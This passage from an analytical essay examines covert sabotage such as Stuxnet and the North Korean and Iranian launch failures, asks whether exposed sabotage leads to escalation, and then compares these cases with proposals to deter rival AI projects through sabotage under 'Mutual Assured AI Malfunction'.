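- *The escape.* Officials told Obama that the worm had got out through a programming error, the explanation that Langner rejects. Schneier on Security's *Another Stuxnet Post* quotes the engineer Larry Constantine, who also rejects it, because the worm had no means of spreading over the internet.

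The account is probably right that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet together, but it is unreliable on dates and technical details. Some Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but the plant's output is hard to reconcile with a delay of more than about six months.

### The insider at Natanz

Sanger did not identify anyone who carried the worm into the plant. In *Revealed*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that the CIA and Mossad asked the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic from a front company. He supplied information that helped the attackers design Stuxnet, and later helped infect the plant. According to The Times of Israel, the report drew on four intelligence sources, one of whom called the engineer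 "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz".

In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, Huib Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, published a different version. It named the infiltrator as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer with an Iranian wife who worked for a transport company in Dubai. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says the newspaper interviewed dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch services, and found that the Dutch government had not known about the mission.

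SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* collected the objections. One of the newspaper's sources said that van Sabben had installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it. Langner replied that a water pump cannot carry Stuxnet. He is right about an ordinary pump, but someone who installs one may bring a laptop or a memory stick, and the early version of Stuxnet spread in engineers' project files. The source may have turned a cover story about pumps into a technical claim. Another source said that Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the attack, had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at one to two billion dollars. The security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the figure. Hayden spoke to the newspaper but would not confirm how Stuxnet was delivered.

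Nobody can interview van Sabben, who died in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek dates his death to two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews dates it to two years after the mission. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says the AIVD's active participation is an assumption. Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying, and his superiors may not have known the full plan.

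The two reports probably have a core of truth, since both describe a man recruited by the Dutch who worked undercover inside Natanz. But they disagree about who he was, and one inaccurate source could account for much of either version.

### What governments have admitted

Kamiński wrote in 2020 that neither the United States nor Israel had ever officially admitted the Stuxnet operation. By June 2012 Washington had acknowledged developing cyberweapons but had not admitted using them. Hayden told Sanger that Stuxnet was the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction and that "somebody crossed the Rubicon", but he did not name the attacker.

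The Dutch government has been just as careful. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament, the foreign minister declined to comment on any Dutch role but said that the AIVD had checked Modderkolk's book before publication for state secrets and danger to individuals. This check does not confirm the story, because a service might check a false account in the same way. When Iran's foreign ministry asked about the report, the Dutch said only that the journalist was responsible for it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Ministers* (2024), the government again refused to comment and would not say whether anyone had investigated van Sabben's death.

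### How much certainty a target needs

A government can be certain of a culprit without being able to prove it to anyone else, because the proof may depend on an informer or an intercepted call that it cannot reveal. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, who in 2012 described an attack on computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. Most of the press concluded that he was accusing Iran, but he presented no evidence.

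A target needs only private certainty to respond in secret or quietly replace suppliers, but it must still weigh the harm of a mistake. Suppose that punishing the right country brings the target a gain of 1 and punishing an innocent one brings a loss of 4. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile only when p > 4(1 − p), which means p is above 80 per cent. A mistake does less harm if the suspect is already an enemy, and if the loss is 1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

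Iran could act against the United States or Israel without a confession from Washington, but it would have needed public proof to win over other governments or bring a legal claim, and no one could cross-examine Sanger's unnamed officials. Kamiński notes that Iran made no complaint to international institutions even after the reports appeared. A complaint would also have drawn attention to how badly Iran had guarded its most sensitive plant.

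### Missiles that fail anyway

In March 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The aim was to make test launches fail in their first seconds. The reporters pointed to the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

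Whether that record suggests sabotage depends on how often the missile would have failed without it. If failures are independent, the chance of at least seven in eight tests is:

| Failure rate of each test | Chance of seven or more failures |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent, as for a mature missile | Less than one in a million |
| 50 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 90 per cent, as sabotage might produce | 81 per cent |

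The Musudan's record would be overwhelming evidence of sabotage if the missile would otherwise have failed as rarely as a mature one. But if 70 per cent of launches would have failed anyway, the record is only about three times as likely with sabotage as without it. Someone who initially thought sabotage 10 per cent likely should raise that to 26 per cent. Even that is too high, because the failures were probably not independent. The first five came within about ten weeks, which left engineers little time to correct a design fault.

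The article acknowledged that manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence could also explain the failures. The following month, Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's weapons, argued in *Foreign Policy* that most of the missiles North Korea had tested since 2014 had worked and that new designs often fail. A general sabotage campaign should have affected more types of missile, although attackers might have had access to only one.

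Later tests support Lewis. Some American officials believed the attacks had delayed North Korea's ability to threaten American cities by several years. But four months after the article, North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile with a different engine. The Americans may have lost their access by then, but a poor engine in the Musudan explains both the failures and the recovery more simply.

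In February 2019 Sanger and Broad described a similar campaign against Iran. By their account, the Bush administration had created a programme to slip faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chain, and the Trump administration had recently accelerated it. They reported that 67 per cent of Iran's orbital launches had failed over 11 years, against 5 per cent for similar launches worldwide. But most of the launches in the worldwide figure were by experienced builders. America's first attempt at a satellite launcher, the Vanguard rocket of 1957–59, failed in 8 of 11 launches, or 73 per cent. The sabotage programme may well have existed, and some of its parts may have reached Iranian rockets, but the failure rate adds almost no evidence beyond what the officials said.

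The report did give Iran a reason to look for sabotage. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told NBC a few days later that sabotage was quite possible and that his government was investigating. In August 2019 a rocket exploded on its launch pad in Iran. President Trump posted a photograph of the damage and wrote that the United States had not been involved, and Iran's government blamed a technical fault. A saboteur can easily deny involvement, but in this case both governments gave the same innocent explanation.

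### Blaming sabotage for one's own mistakes

A target that expects sabotage may suspect it where there is none. In January 2012 Vladimir Popovkin, the head of Russia's space agency, hinted that foreign interference might have stranded Phobos-Grunt, a probe meant for a moon of Mars. The official inquiry blamed a computer restart, probably caused by cosmic rays striking chips unsuitable for space. If engineers had believed Popovkin, they might have used the same chips again.

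Suspicion of sabotage can also be convenient for those in charge. In 1928 the Soviet Union tried 53 engineers and managers from the Shakhty coalfield for wrecking the mines on behalf of foreign enemies, and executed five of them. Old equipment and untrained workers were enough to explain the accidents, but the trial shifted the blame away from the government.

At Natanz, the Iranians' suspicion of sabotage added to the disruption. Sanger writes that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and one official told him that they "overreacted". If three machines fail and take 30 days to replace, the plant loses 90 machine-days. If it also stops the other 161 for those 30 days, it loses 4,920, almost 55 times as many. The inspectors' cameras showed workers removing centrifuges that had appeared to run well. Zetter's *Zero Day* adds that the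 worm continued to undermine the engineers' confidence in their equipment after its discovery.

Some of Iran's precautions made more sense. Sanger reports that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. This cost little and gave the operators reports that Stuxnet could not alter.

### Who leaks, and how soon

Officials have many reasons to talk, and each distorts the story differently. Sanger's article, published five months before Obama stood for re-election, shows him closely involved in a daring operation. One briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code that escaped. Langner found most of Sanger's account consistent with his own research, but suspected that a source was shifting the blame for a side effect of the worm's design. Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet* quotes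 a Dutch source complaining that "the Americans used us", which suggests resentment.

Leaking can also end a career. The Justice Department investigated Sanger's sources, and in October 2016 General Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters. He said he had not been the original source and had talked to the reporters to protect American interests. Obama pardoned him three months later. Scherpenisse points out that leaking state secrets is a crime in the Netherlands too, so sources there had good reason to stay anonymous.

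For Stuxnet, forensic work came first, and leaks added what the code could not show:

| What became public | When | Time since the worm's discovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges as the target | November 2010 | 5 months | Code analysts |
| The joint operation and its code name | June 2012 | 2 years | Unnamed officials |
| An insider recruited by the Dutch | September 2019 | 9 years | Unnamed intelligence sources |
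| Van Sabben's name | January 2024 | More than 13 years | Unnamed sources and other interviews |

The analysts' work probably also made the later leaks more likely. emptywheel's *StuxNet* quotes an interview in which Sanger said the real leaker was whoever made the mistake that let the worm out. Once the code was public, reporters had something to ask about, and officials who talked were no longer revealing that an attack had taken place.

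When outsiders had nothing to examine, exposure depended on someone from the saboteur's own side disclosing the operation, and the delay varied widely. Operation Merlin became public after about six years, the doctored exports to the Soviet Union after about fourteen, and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG after fifty. The missile reports came sooner, about three years after Obama's order in North Korea's case. But no outsider had examined a doctored part or malicious code from either country's missiles, so officials had said who was responsible before anyone could show that sabotage had brought down a rocket.

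## Conflict records, war games and surveys: whether discovered sabotage leads to escalation

Once Iran knew that software had been used to attack Natanz, it could have escalated by responding with something more violent, wider or more open than the worm. At first it mostly played down the attack. On 29 November 2010, the day President Ahmadinejad admitted to limited trouble with centrifuges, bombers in Tehran killed one nuclear scientist and wounded another. Iranian officials blamed Israel and the West for the bombings, but Iran's negotiators still met six world powers in Geneva a week later.

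Iran also invested in its own cyber forces, setting up a cyber defence command in late 2010 and a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. Stuxnet was one reason, but the government's fear of its own citizens probably explains the early growth at least as well. Protesters had organised online after the disputed election of June 2009, and that December a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army defaced Twitter, six months before anyone found Stuxnet. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch firm that issued website certificates, and forged certificates that somebody used to spy on about 300,000 internet users in Iran.

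### Banks, oil and a casino

The Cato Institute argues that Stuxnet provoked Iran into waves of cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. Each attack also followed a more recent provocation.

| Target | Attack began | Time since Stuxnet's discovery | Nearest other provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | December 2011 | 18 months | Sanctions on Iran's central bank, the same month |
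| Saudi Aramco | August 2012 | 26 months | Attack on Iran's oil industry, four months earlier |
| Las Vegas Sands | February 2014 | 44 months | Its owner's speech, under four months earlier |

According to a 2016 American indictment, seven Iranians working for the Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of 46 companies, most of them banks, on at least 176 days. A group that claimed the attacks said it was angry about an anti-Islamic film, but the attacks began months before the film appeared. An NSA briefing paper from April 2013, later published by *The Intercept*, described the attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, which could mean both Stuxnet and the sanctions. The choice of banks points to the sanctions, which cut Iranian banks off from the main international payment-messaging network in March 2012, while the attacks were under way.

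The attack on Aramco erased data on about 30,000 computers, though oil production continued. Revenge for Stuxnet would not explain why Iran picked a Saudi oil company, but other events that year might. In April 2012 somebody had erased data at Iran's own oil ministry and national oil company, and according to the NSA paper, Iran had learned from the experience. Europe's embargo on Iranian oil had also taken full effect in July, and Saudi Arabia was helping to replace the lost supply.

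Of the cyberattacks linked to Iran, the one on Las Vegas Sands is the hardest to explain as a response to Stuxnet. In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, who controlled the casino company, proposed that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. The hackers who later attacked the company wiped computers and posted messages on its websites condemning calls to use weapons of mass destruction. The US director of national intelligence publicly blamed Iran a year after the attack.

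Stuxnet may still have set a precedent by persuading Iran's leaders that cyberattacks were worth developing and that others would use them first. Iran's own cyberattacks hit a wider range of targets than Stuxnet, including private companies and a third country, but killed nobody. Iran seems to have used violence only in response to violence. In February 2012 an attacker stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli diplomat's car in New Delhi. Israel blamed Iran, where bombs of the same kind had killed nuclear scientists.

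### Natanz again, 2020 and 2021

An explosion on 2 July 2020 wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials soon said they knew the cause but would not disclose it for security reasons. In late August a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation called the explosion sabotage. Two weeks later the organisation's head announced that Iran was building a replacement hall inside the nearby mountains, where it would be harder to bomb or sabotage.

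That November, gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Parliament responded within days with a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to some inspections. Iran resumed enriching to that level in January 2021.

On 11 April 2021 the power failed at Natanz and many centrifuges broke. Iran accused Israel of "nuclear terrorism". Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that restoring production could take at least nine months. But on 13 April Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it began three days later. President Hassan Rouhani described the decision as a response to the saboteurs' malice.

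Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the separative work needed to reach weapon grade (90 per cent), according to the standard formula. This assumes that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 during enrichment to 60 per cent, and 20 per cent from there to 90. Sabotage that broke thousands of centrifuges could therefore leave Iran closer to a bomb if the surviving ones switched to producing more highly enriched uranium.

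The timing leaves little doubt that the power failure triggered the announcement, but Iran might have gone above 20 per cent anyway. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019, and talks on restoring it had opened in Vienna five days before the power failed. Higher enrichment would have given Iran useful leverage in those talks even without the damage to Natanz.

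### Open war

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. By then Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day.

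On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel started a much larger war with hundreds of air strikes across Iran, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the region, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire agreed in June collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict had not ended by early December.

Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) describes how the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded renewed access because nobody could verify the stock of enriched uranium. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*,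 Iran had raised the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent. After Stuxnet, outsiders could estimate the damage from quarterly counts of centrifuges, but they have no such counts for the bombed plants.

### Did sabotage postpone the war or help to bring it on?

On one reading, sabotage delayed war for years by giving American presidents an alternative to bombing Natanz and a way to show Israel that they were acting. The first air raids came fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered.

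The worm directly accounts for little of that time, since it delayed enrichment by perhaps six months at most. To account for more, it would have had to change decisions in Washington and Jerusalem. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister during those years, gave other reasons why Israel didn't strike, in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that he and the prime minister had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012, but that the army's chief of staff said his forces weren't ready the first year, two ministers backed out the second, and the plan clashed with a joint exercise with the Americans the third. Stuxnet may still have contributed, since doubtful ministers could have found it easier to say no while another method seemed to be working. The 2015 nuclear deal probably did more, because it cut the programme back and placed it under inspection.

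The other reading is that sabotage hardened the programme and only delayed the war. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, concluded that Iran deliberately expanded enrichment to show that pressure without concessions would fail, according to the Cato Institute. Iran had 164 centrifuges running in 2003, when it offered Washington intrusive inspections, and the 2015 deal let it keep 5,060. Most of that growth came from a wider dispute over sanctions and enrichment, in which sabotage was one of several pressures. Iran also agreed to send low-enriched uranium abroad in 2010, when the worm was active but not yet discovered, so that concession can't have been a response to known sabotage.

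The second reading fits the attacks of 2020 and 2021 better than it fits Stuxnet. After those later attacks, Iran moved work underground, restricted inspections and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which became a main argument for bombing. But the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018 probably did more to bring on the war than any act of sabotage, because it ended the limits that had kept Iran's stock small.

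A milder example from 2019 also had mixed results. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States launched covert cyber operations against Iranian military systems instead. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, welcomed this as a way to respond without killing anyone. Iran did not visibly retaliate for the cyber operations. But within seven months, drones and missiles had struck Saudi oil plants, an attack Iran denied carrying out, and the United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

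### Counting incidents

Researchers have collected many cases because one country's history cannot show how often sabotage leads to escalation. Valeriano and Maness (2018) complained in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that writers on cyber security drew dramatic conclusions from very few observations. Their database covers incidents between rival states.

The version of the dataset described in Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 per cent, simple disruption 28 per cent, and more serious attacks that degrade a target's systems 10.7 per cent. The researchers grade severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths. A few incidents score five or six, and none scores higher.

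Only 2.8 per cent of the operations won a concession, down from 4.5 per cent in an earlier version of the dataset, which had 266 incidents. Both percentages amount to about twelve cases, so the 167 added incidents seem to include no new concessions, unless the team also reclassified old ones. This record gives a government little reason to expect that sabotaging a rival will change its policy.

These figures support the view that most cyber conflict stays limited, but they are weaker evidence about sabotage, because only about 46 of the 433 incidents were degrading attacks. Even if none of the 46 had led to military force, the true risk could still be substantial. If each attack had a 6 per cent chance of leading to military force, there would still be about a 1 in 17 chance that none of the 46 would do so.

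The database also leaves out incidents that nobody has publicly attributed. States tend to attack when they expect the victim to put up with the damage, so the same attacks might have ended differently in the middle of a crisis.

### Asking people what they would do

Survey experiments avoid that last problem because the researcher decides who reads about which attack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one in Good Authority, a political science publication. They gave almost 1,100 Americans accounts of an attack on critical infrastructure that differed in method and damage. When the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one.

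So identical damage provoked less anger when a cyberattack caused it. Kreps and Schneider published further experiments in 2019, and Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) summarises the result in the same way. But 42 per cent is still a large share to support bombing another country. The respondents also had to imagine the attack, since no cyberattack has ever killed thousands.

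Hedgecock and Sukin think the method of attack matters less than its secrecy, by which they mean how confidently and how soon a government can name the attacker. *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (Georgia Tech, 2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation varied with the likelihood that the suspected country was guilty. Respondents chose between cases such as a 70 per cent chance that China was guilty and a 40 per cent chance that Britain was.

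*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, reports a less reassuring result. It distinguishes deniability from doubt about who was responsible. Russia, for example, can deny sending unmarked soldiers into Ukraine even if everyone knows it did. In experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to choose an escalatory response, but the responses they chose were milder. One possible reason they escalated more often is deterrence, since letting a deniable attack pass may invite another.

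Whether that combination is safer depends on what happens after the response. Suppose, using invented figures, that open attacks draw a forceful response 40 per cent of the time, with a severity of 10, and deniable ones 50 per cent of the time, with a severity of 6. The average severity per attack falls from 4 to 3, but there are a quarter more responses, and each one could hit the wrong target.

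Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano tested whether people are less likely to escalate a crisis when they can respond with cyber weapons. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), published by the Atlantic Council, reports 2,993 answers from the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Half of the respondents could choose cyber responses as well as ordinary ones. Separately, half learned that the crisis had begun with a cyber incident. Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, at 9.9 per cent in the United States, 15.8 per cent in Russia and 5.5 per cent in Israel.

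They conclude that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis. Adding up their results for all three countries gives a different impression:

| Choice | With cyber options | Without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 | 680 |
| Respond in proportion | 651 | 663 |
| Escalate | 156 | 155 |

The two groups were almost the same size and behaved almost identically. This is decent evidence that cyber options did not make people more aggressive, but hardly any evidence that they made people less aggressive. The best support for the claim that cyber options offer a way out is that Americans chose a military show of force 110 times without them and only 66 times with them. But adding any new options to the list would draw some choices away from every existing one.

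All these surveys measure what people say they want when they first hear of an attack. Presidents and generals have secret intelligence, advisers and more time, and they must live with the consequences. The surveys are most useful for showing how much public pressure a leader might face.

### War games

War games put players in an official's position and make them choose a response. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, presents Schneider's review of American government games, in which officials showed restraint after cyberattacks. Schneider offers two explanations. The United States may be strong enough to absorb an attack without replying. If so, a weaker state might behave differently. Or damage done by software may not provoke the urge to fight, in which case other states should show restraint too.

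*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) used games with random assignment and found that players with cyber options escalated less because they used them instead of conventional ones. In an earlier game with the same two states, Green and Purple, Valeriano and Jensen split 400 players, more than half of them students and a quarter soldiers, into four equal groups. Only 20 players wanted to escalate.

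That game's results were mixed for victims of a cyberattack. When the rival had apparently not used cyber means, 57 of 100 players with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28 of 100 without them. When the rival apparently had, the figures were 41 and 44, so cyber options made no real difference to what players wanted at first. But in this second case, players with cyber options went on to choose milder measures than players without them. Of those with cyber options, 29 chose a package of above-average severity, compared with 48 of those without.

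Players also responded later and more tentatively when they were unsure that a government was responsible for an attack, although some were ready to retaliate without complete certainty. This happened in games described in a report republished by the Republic of Agora (2025), in which participants argued over whether the United States was at war. In the Russian scenario, one security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent hackers, and the NSA had not yet decided.

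*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined a more dangerous setting, in which 580 people played through a crisis. Some teams had secret access to the rival's nuclear command system, and some knew their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their secret access too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. A saboteur's overconfidence may therefore add more to the risk of escalation than a victim's anger.

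Nobody knows how well these findings would hold in a real crisis. Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, points out that no two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyber operations against each other during a military confrontation, and that the academic research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would calm one. His objection is weaker for peacetime sabotage, where the incident data and the war games at least agree with each other.

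### Why rivals sometimes keep quiet together

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson offers an explanation for this restraint. His main example is the Korean War. From late 1950, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American commanders found out, but their government said nothing. If the American public had known, it might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union, which neither government wanted. Carson argues that rivals can therefore have a common interest in secrecy. Leaders are under less pressure to respond to an act that their public doesn't know about. By staying silent, they also signal to the other side that they want to keep the conflict limited.

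The argument explains silence about sabotage that the target has recognised, but it does not apply to sabotage mistaken for a fault. It also depends on both sides staying silent. A single official or minister who publicly boasts or complains about the sabotage can bring back the pressure to respond.

Two Israeli attacks fit Carson's argument quite well. After Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, it stayed silent for more than a decade. Syria claimed the planes had hit a disused military building. It cleared the site and did not retaliate. In April 2021, Israeli media credited Mossad with the power failure at Natanz almost at once, and Iran announced a public reprisal within two days. But Syria was much weaker than Iran, so it had fewer ways to respond in any case. Iran's mild public reaction to Stuxnet in 2010 is also consistent with the argument, although embarrassment would have led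 Iran to make the same statements.

### What secrecy can't do

Secrecy can also cause the escalation it is supposed to prevent. Buchanan and Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how this might happen. Before a state can attack a network, it has to break in and prepare, sometimes months ahead. A rival that finds the intruder during a crisis may conclude that an attack is about to begin and strike first, even if the intruder was only collecting intelligence. Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that existing studies find little connection between cyberattacks and escalation.

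Iran could have faced this problem. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that, alongside the sabotage of Natanz, the United States had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if war broke out. An Iranian engineer who found American code in a power station in 2012 could not have known whether it would be used that night, in a future war or never. Suspicion left over from Stuxnet would have made an imminent attack seem more likely.

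The risk of escalation probably depends on how tense relations already are. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in fairly calm periods but may invite war once a serious crisis has begun. If so, crisis planners could be right to fear escalation even though the incident data show little of it.

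Hidden sabotage is also a poor deterrent. If Iran's weapons engineers thought their own designs were failing, fast16 could not have frightened them off. A saboteur could reveal the operation afterwards as a warning, but would then lose the access and the method. War on the Rocks argues that demonstrating a cyber weapon prompts the rival to repair the weakness it used, whereas a test flight makes a missile threat more believable.

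Exposure also did little to deter Iran. It learned about the Stuxnet worm in 2010 and could read about its makers in 2012, but it kept adding centrifuges until the interim agreement of November 2013.

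## Arguments by analogy: what the cases suggest about rival AI developers and AI systems

Hidden sabotage did little to deter Iran, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could stop governments from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

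### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overpower every rival, and one that lost control of it might endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a state's superintelligence project before either could happen, and that a government expecting this would have good reason not to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

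A state would escalate from spying to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks, and might finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage to Stuxnet and point out that AI training gives unpredictable results, which would help to hide an attack. The closest precedent is fast16, which falsified calculations without breaking anything, but the public learned of it only a year after their paper.

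Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later answered Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They name one development that should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved. They want states to discuss such limits in advance and to accept inspections of data centres, eventually with the help of AI. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation. They think the best AI projects are easy to sabotage at present, because they depend on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and most laboratories have lax security.

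### Would sabotage stop a project?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival's AI project. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would plausibly notice interference long before the end, and could then go back to an earlier version. In tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither, though he admits that the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a developer could move training to another site or rebuild a wrecked data centre.

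MIRI also cites Stuxnet, which it says probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. The worm's makers probably kept the damage small on purpose so that Iran would blame its machines. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what sabotage can achieve, but better evidence of how secrecy limits it, since an attack that has to look like accidental failure can't do much more damage than accidental failure would.

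Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored milder attacks. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since sabotage disrupts a project even if nobody learns who did it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about attribution, but the historical cases suggest that it matters more than they allow whether the target recognises the sabotage. A developer that blames bad luck for a failed project has no reason to feel threatened and will probably try again. They want to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which an attack disguised as a fault cannot do. Announcing the policy in advance creates another difficulty, because in the model by Vićić and colleagues, sabotage discourages a target less when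 the target already believes the attacker is capable of it. Chinese engineers who had read an American doctrine of sabotage could blame the Americans for a bad result and persist with a sound design.

### Watching the rival

To sabotage a project in time, a state has to know how far it has got. Jason Ross Arnold sets out four obstacles to knowing this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Counting chips and data centres may mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals. A breakthrough may also come too fast for spies to report it. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, a spy who gets close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

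A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The second mistake might be common. In an invented example, spies watch 1,000 projects, of which 10 are real bids for dominance. They detect 90 per cent of the real ones and raise false alarms about 5 per cent of the others. That gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so if the state acted on every alarm, about 85 per cent of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

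Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That's true, but a state that has promised to act on its intelligence will more often attack when that intelligence is wrong. The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion could produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

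Judging by the known cases, even months would be a short time to prepare sabotage. Stuxnet's makers registered their server addresses two years before the first known copy appeared, and their target used the same type of centrifuge for years. An AI developer replaces its software far more often. Saboteurs who wanted to be ready would have to break in well before any crisis and keep updating their tools, as the makers of fast16 apparently did for ten versions of two programs. A target that discovered such preparations could easily mistake them for the start of an attack.

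### Deterrence without a safe second strike

RAND, an American research organisation, published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later restated its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. If leaders did believe it, they would watch each other with near paranoia, in what the original critique called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

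A formal model helps to explain the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a state must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is the initial cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the required gain V* is 102 when π is 50 per cent and 10,000 when π is 1 per cent. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore make waiting safe for both sides. Waiting is not safe in the model's AI race, because the loser ends up with almost nothing if the winner controls its AI and shares in the ruin if the winner doesn't.

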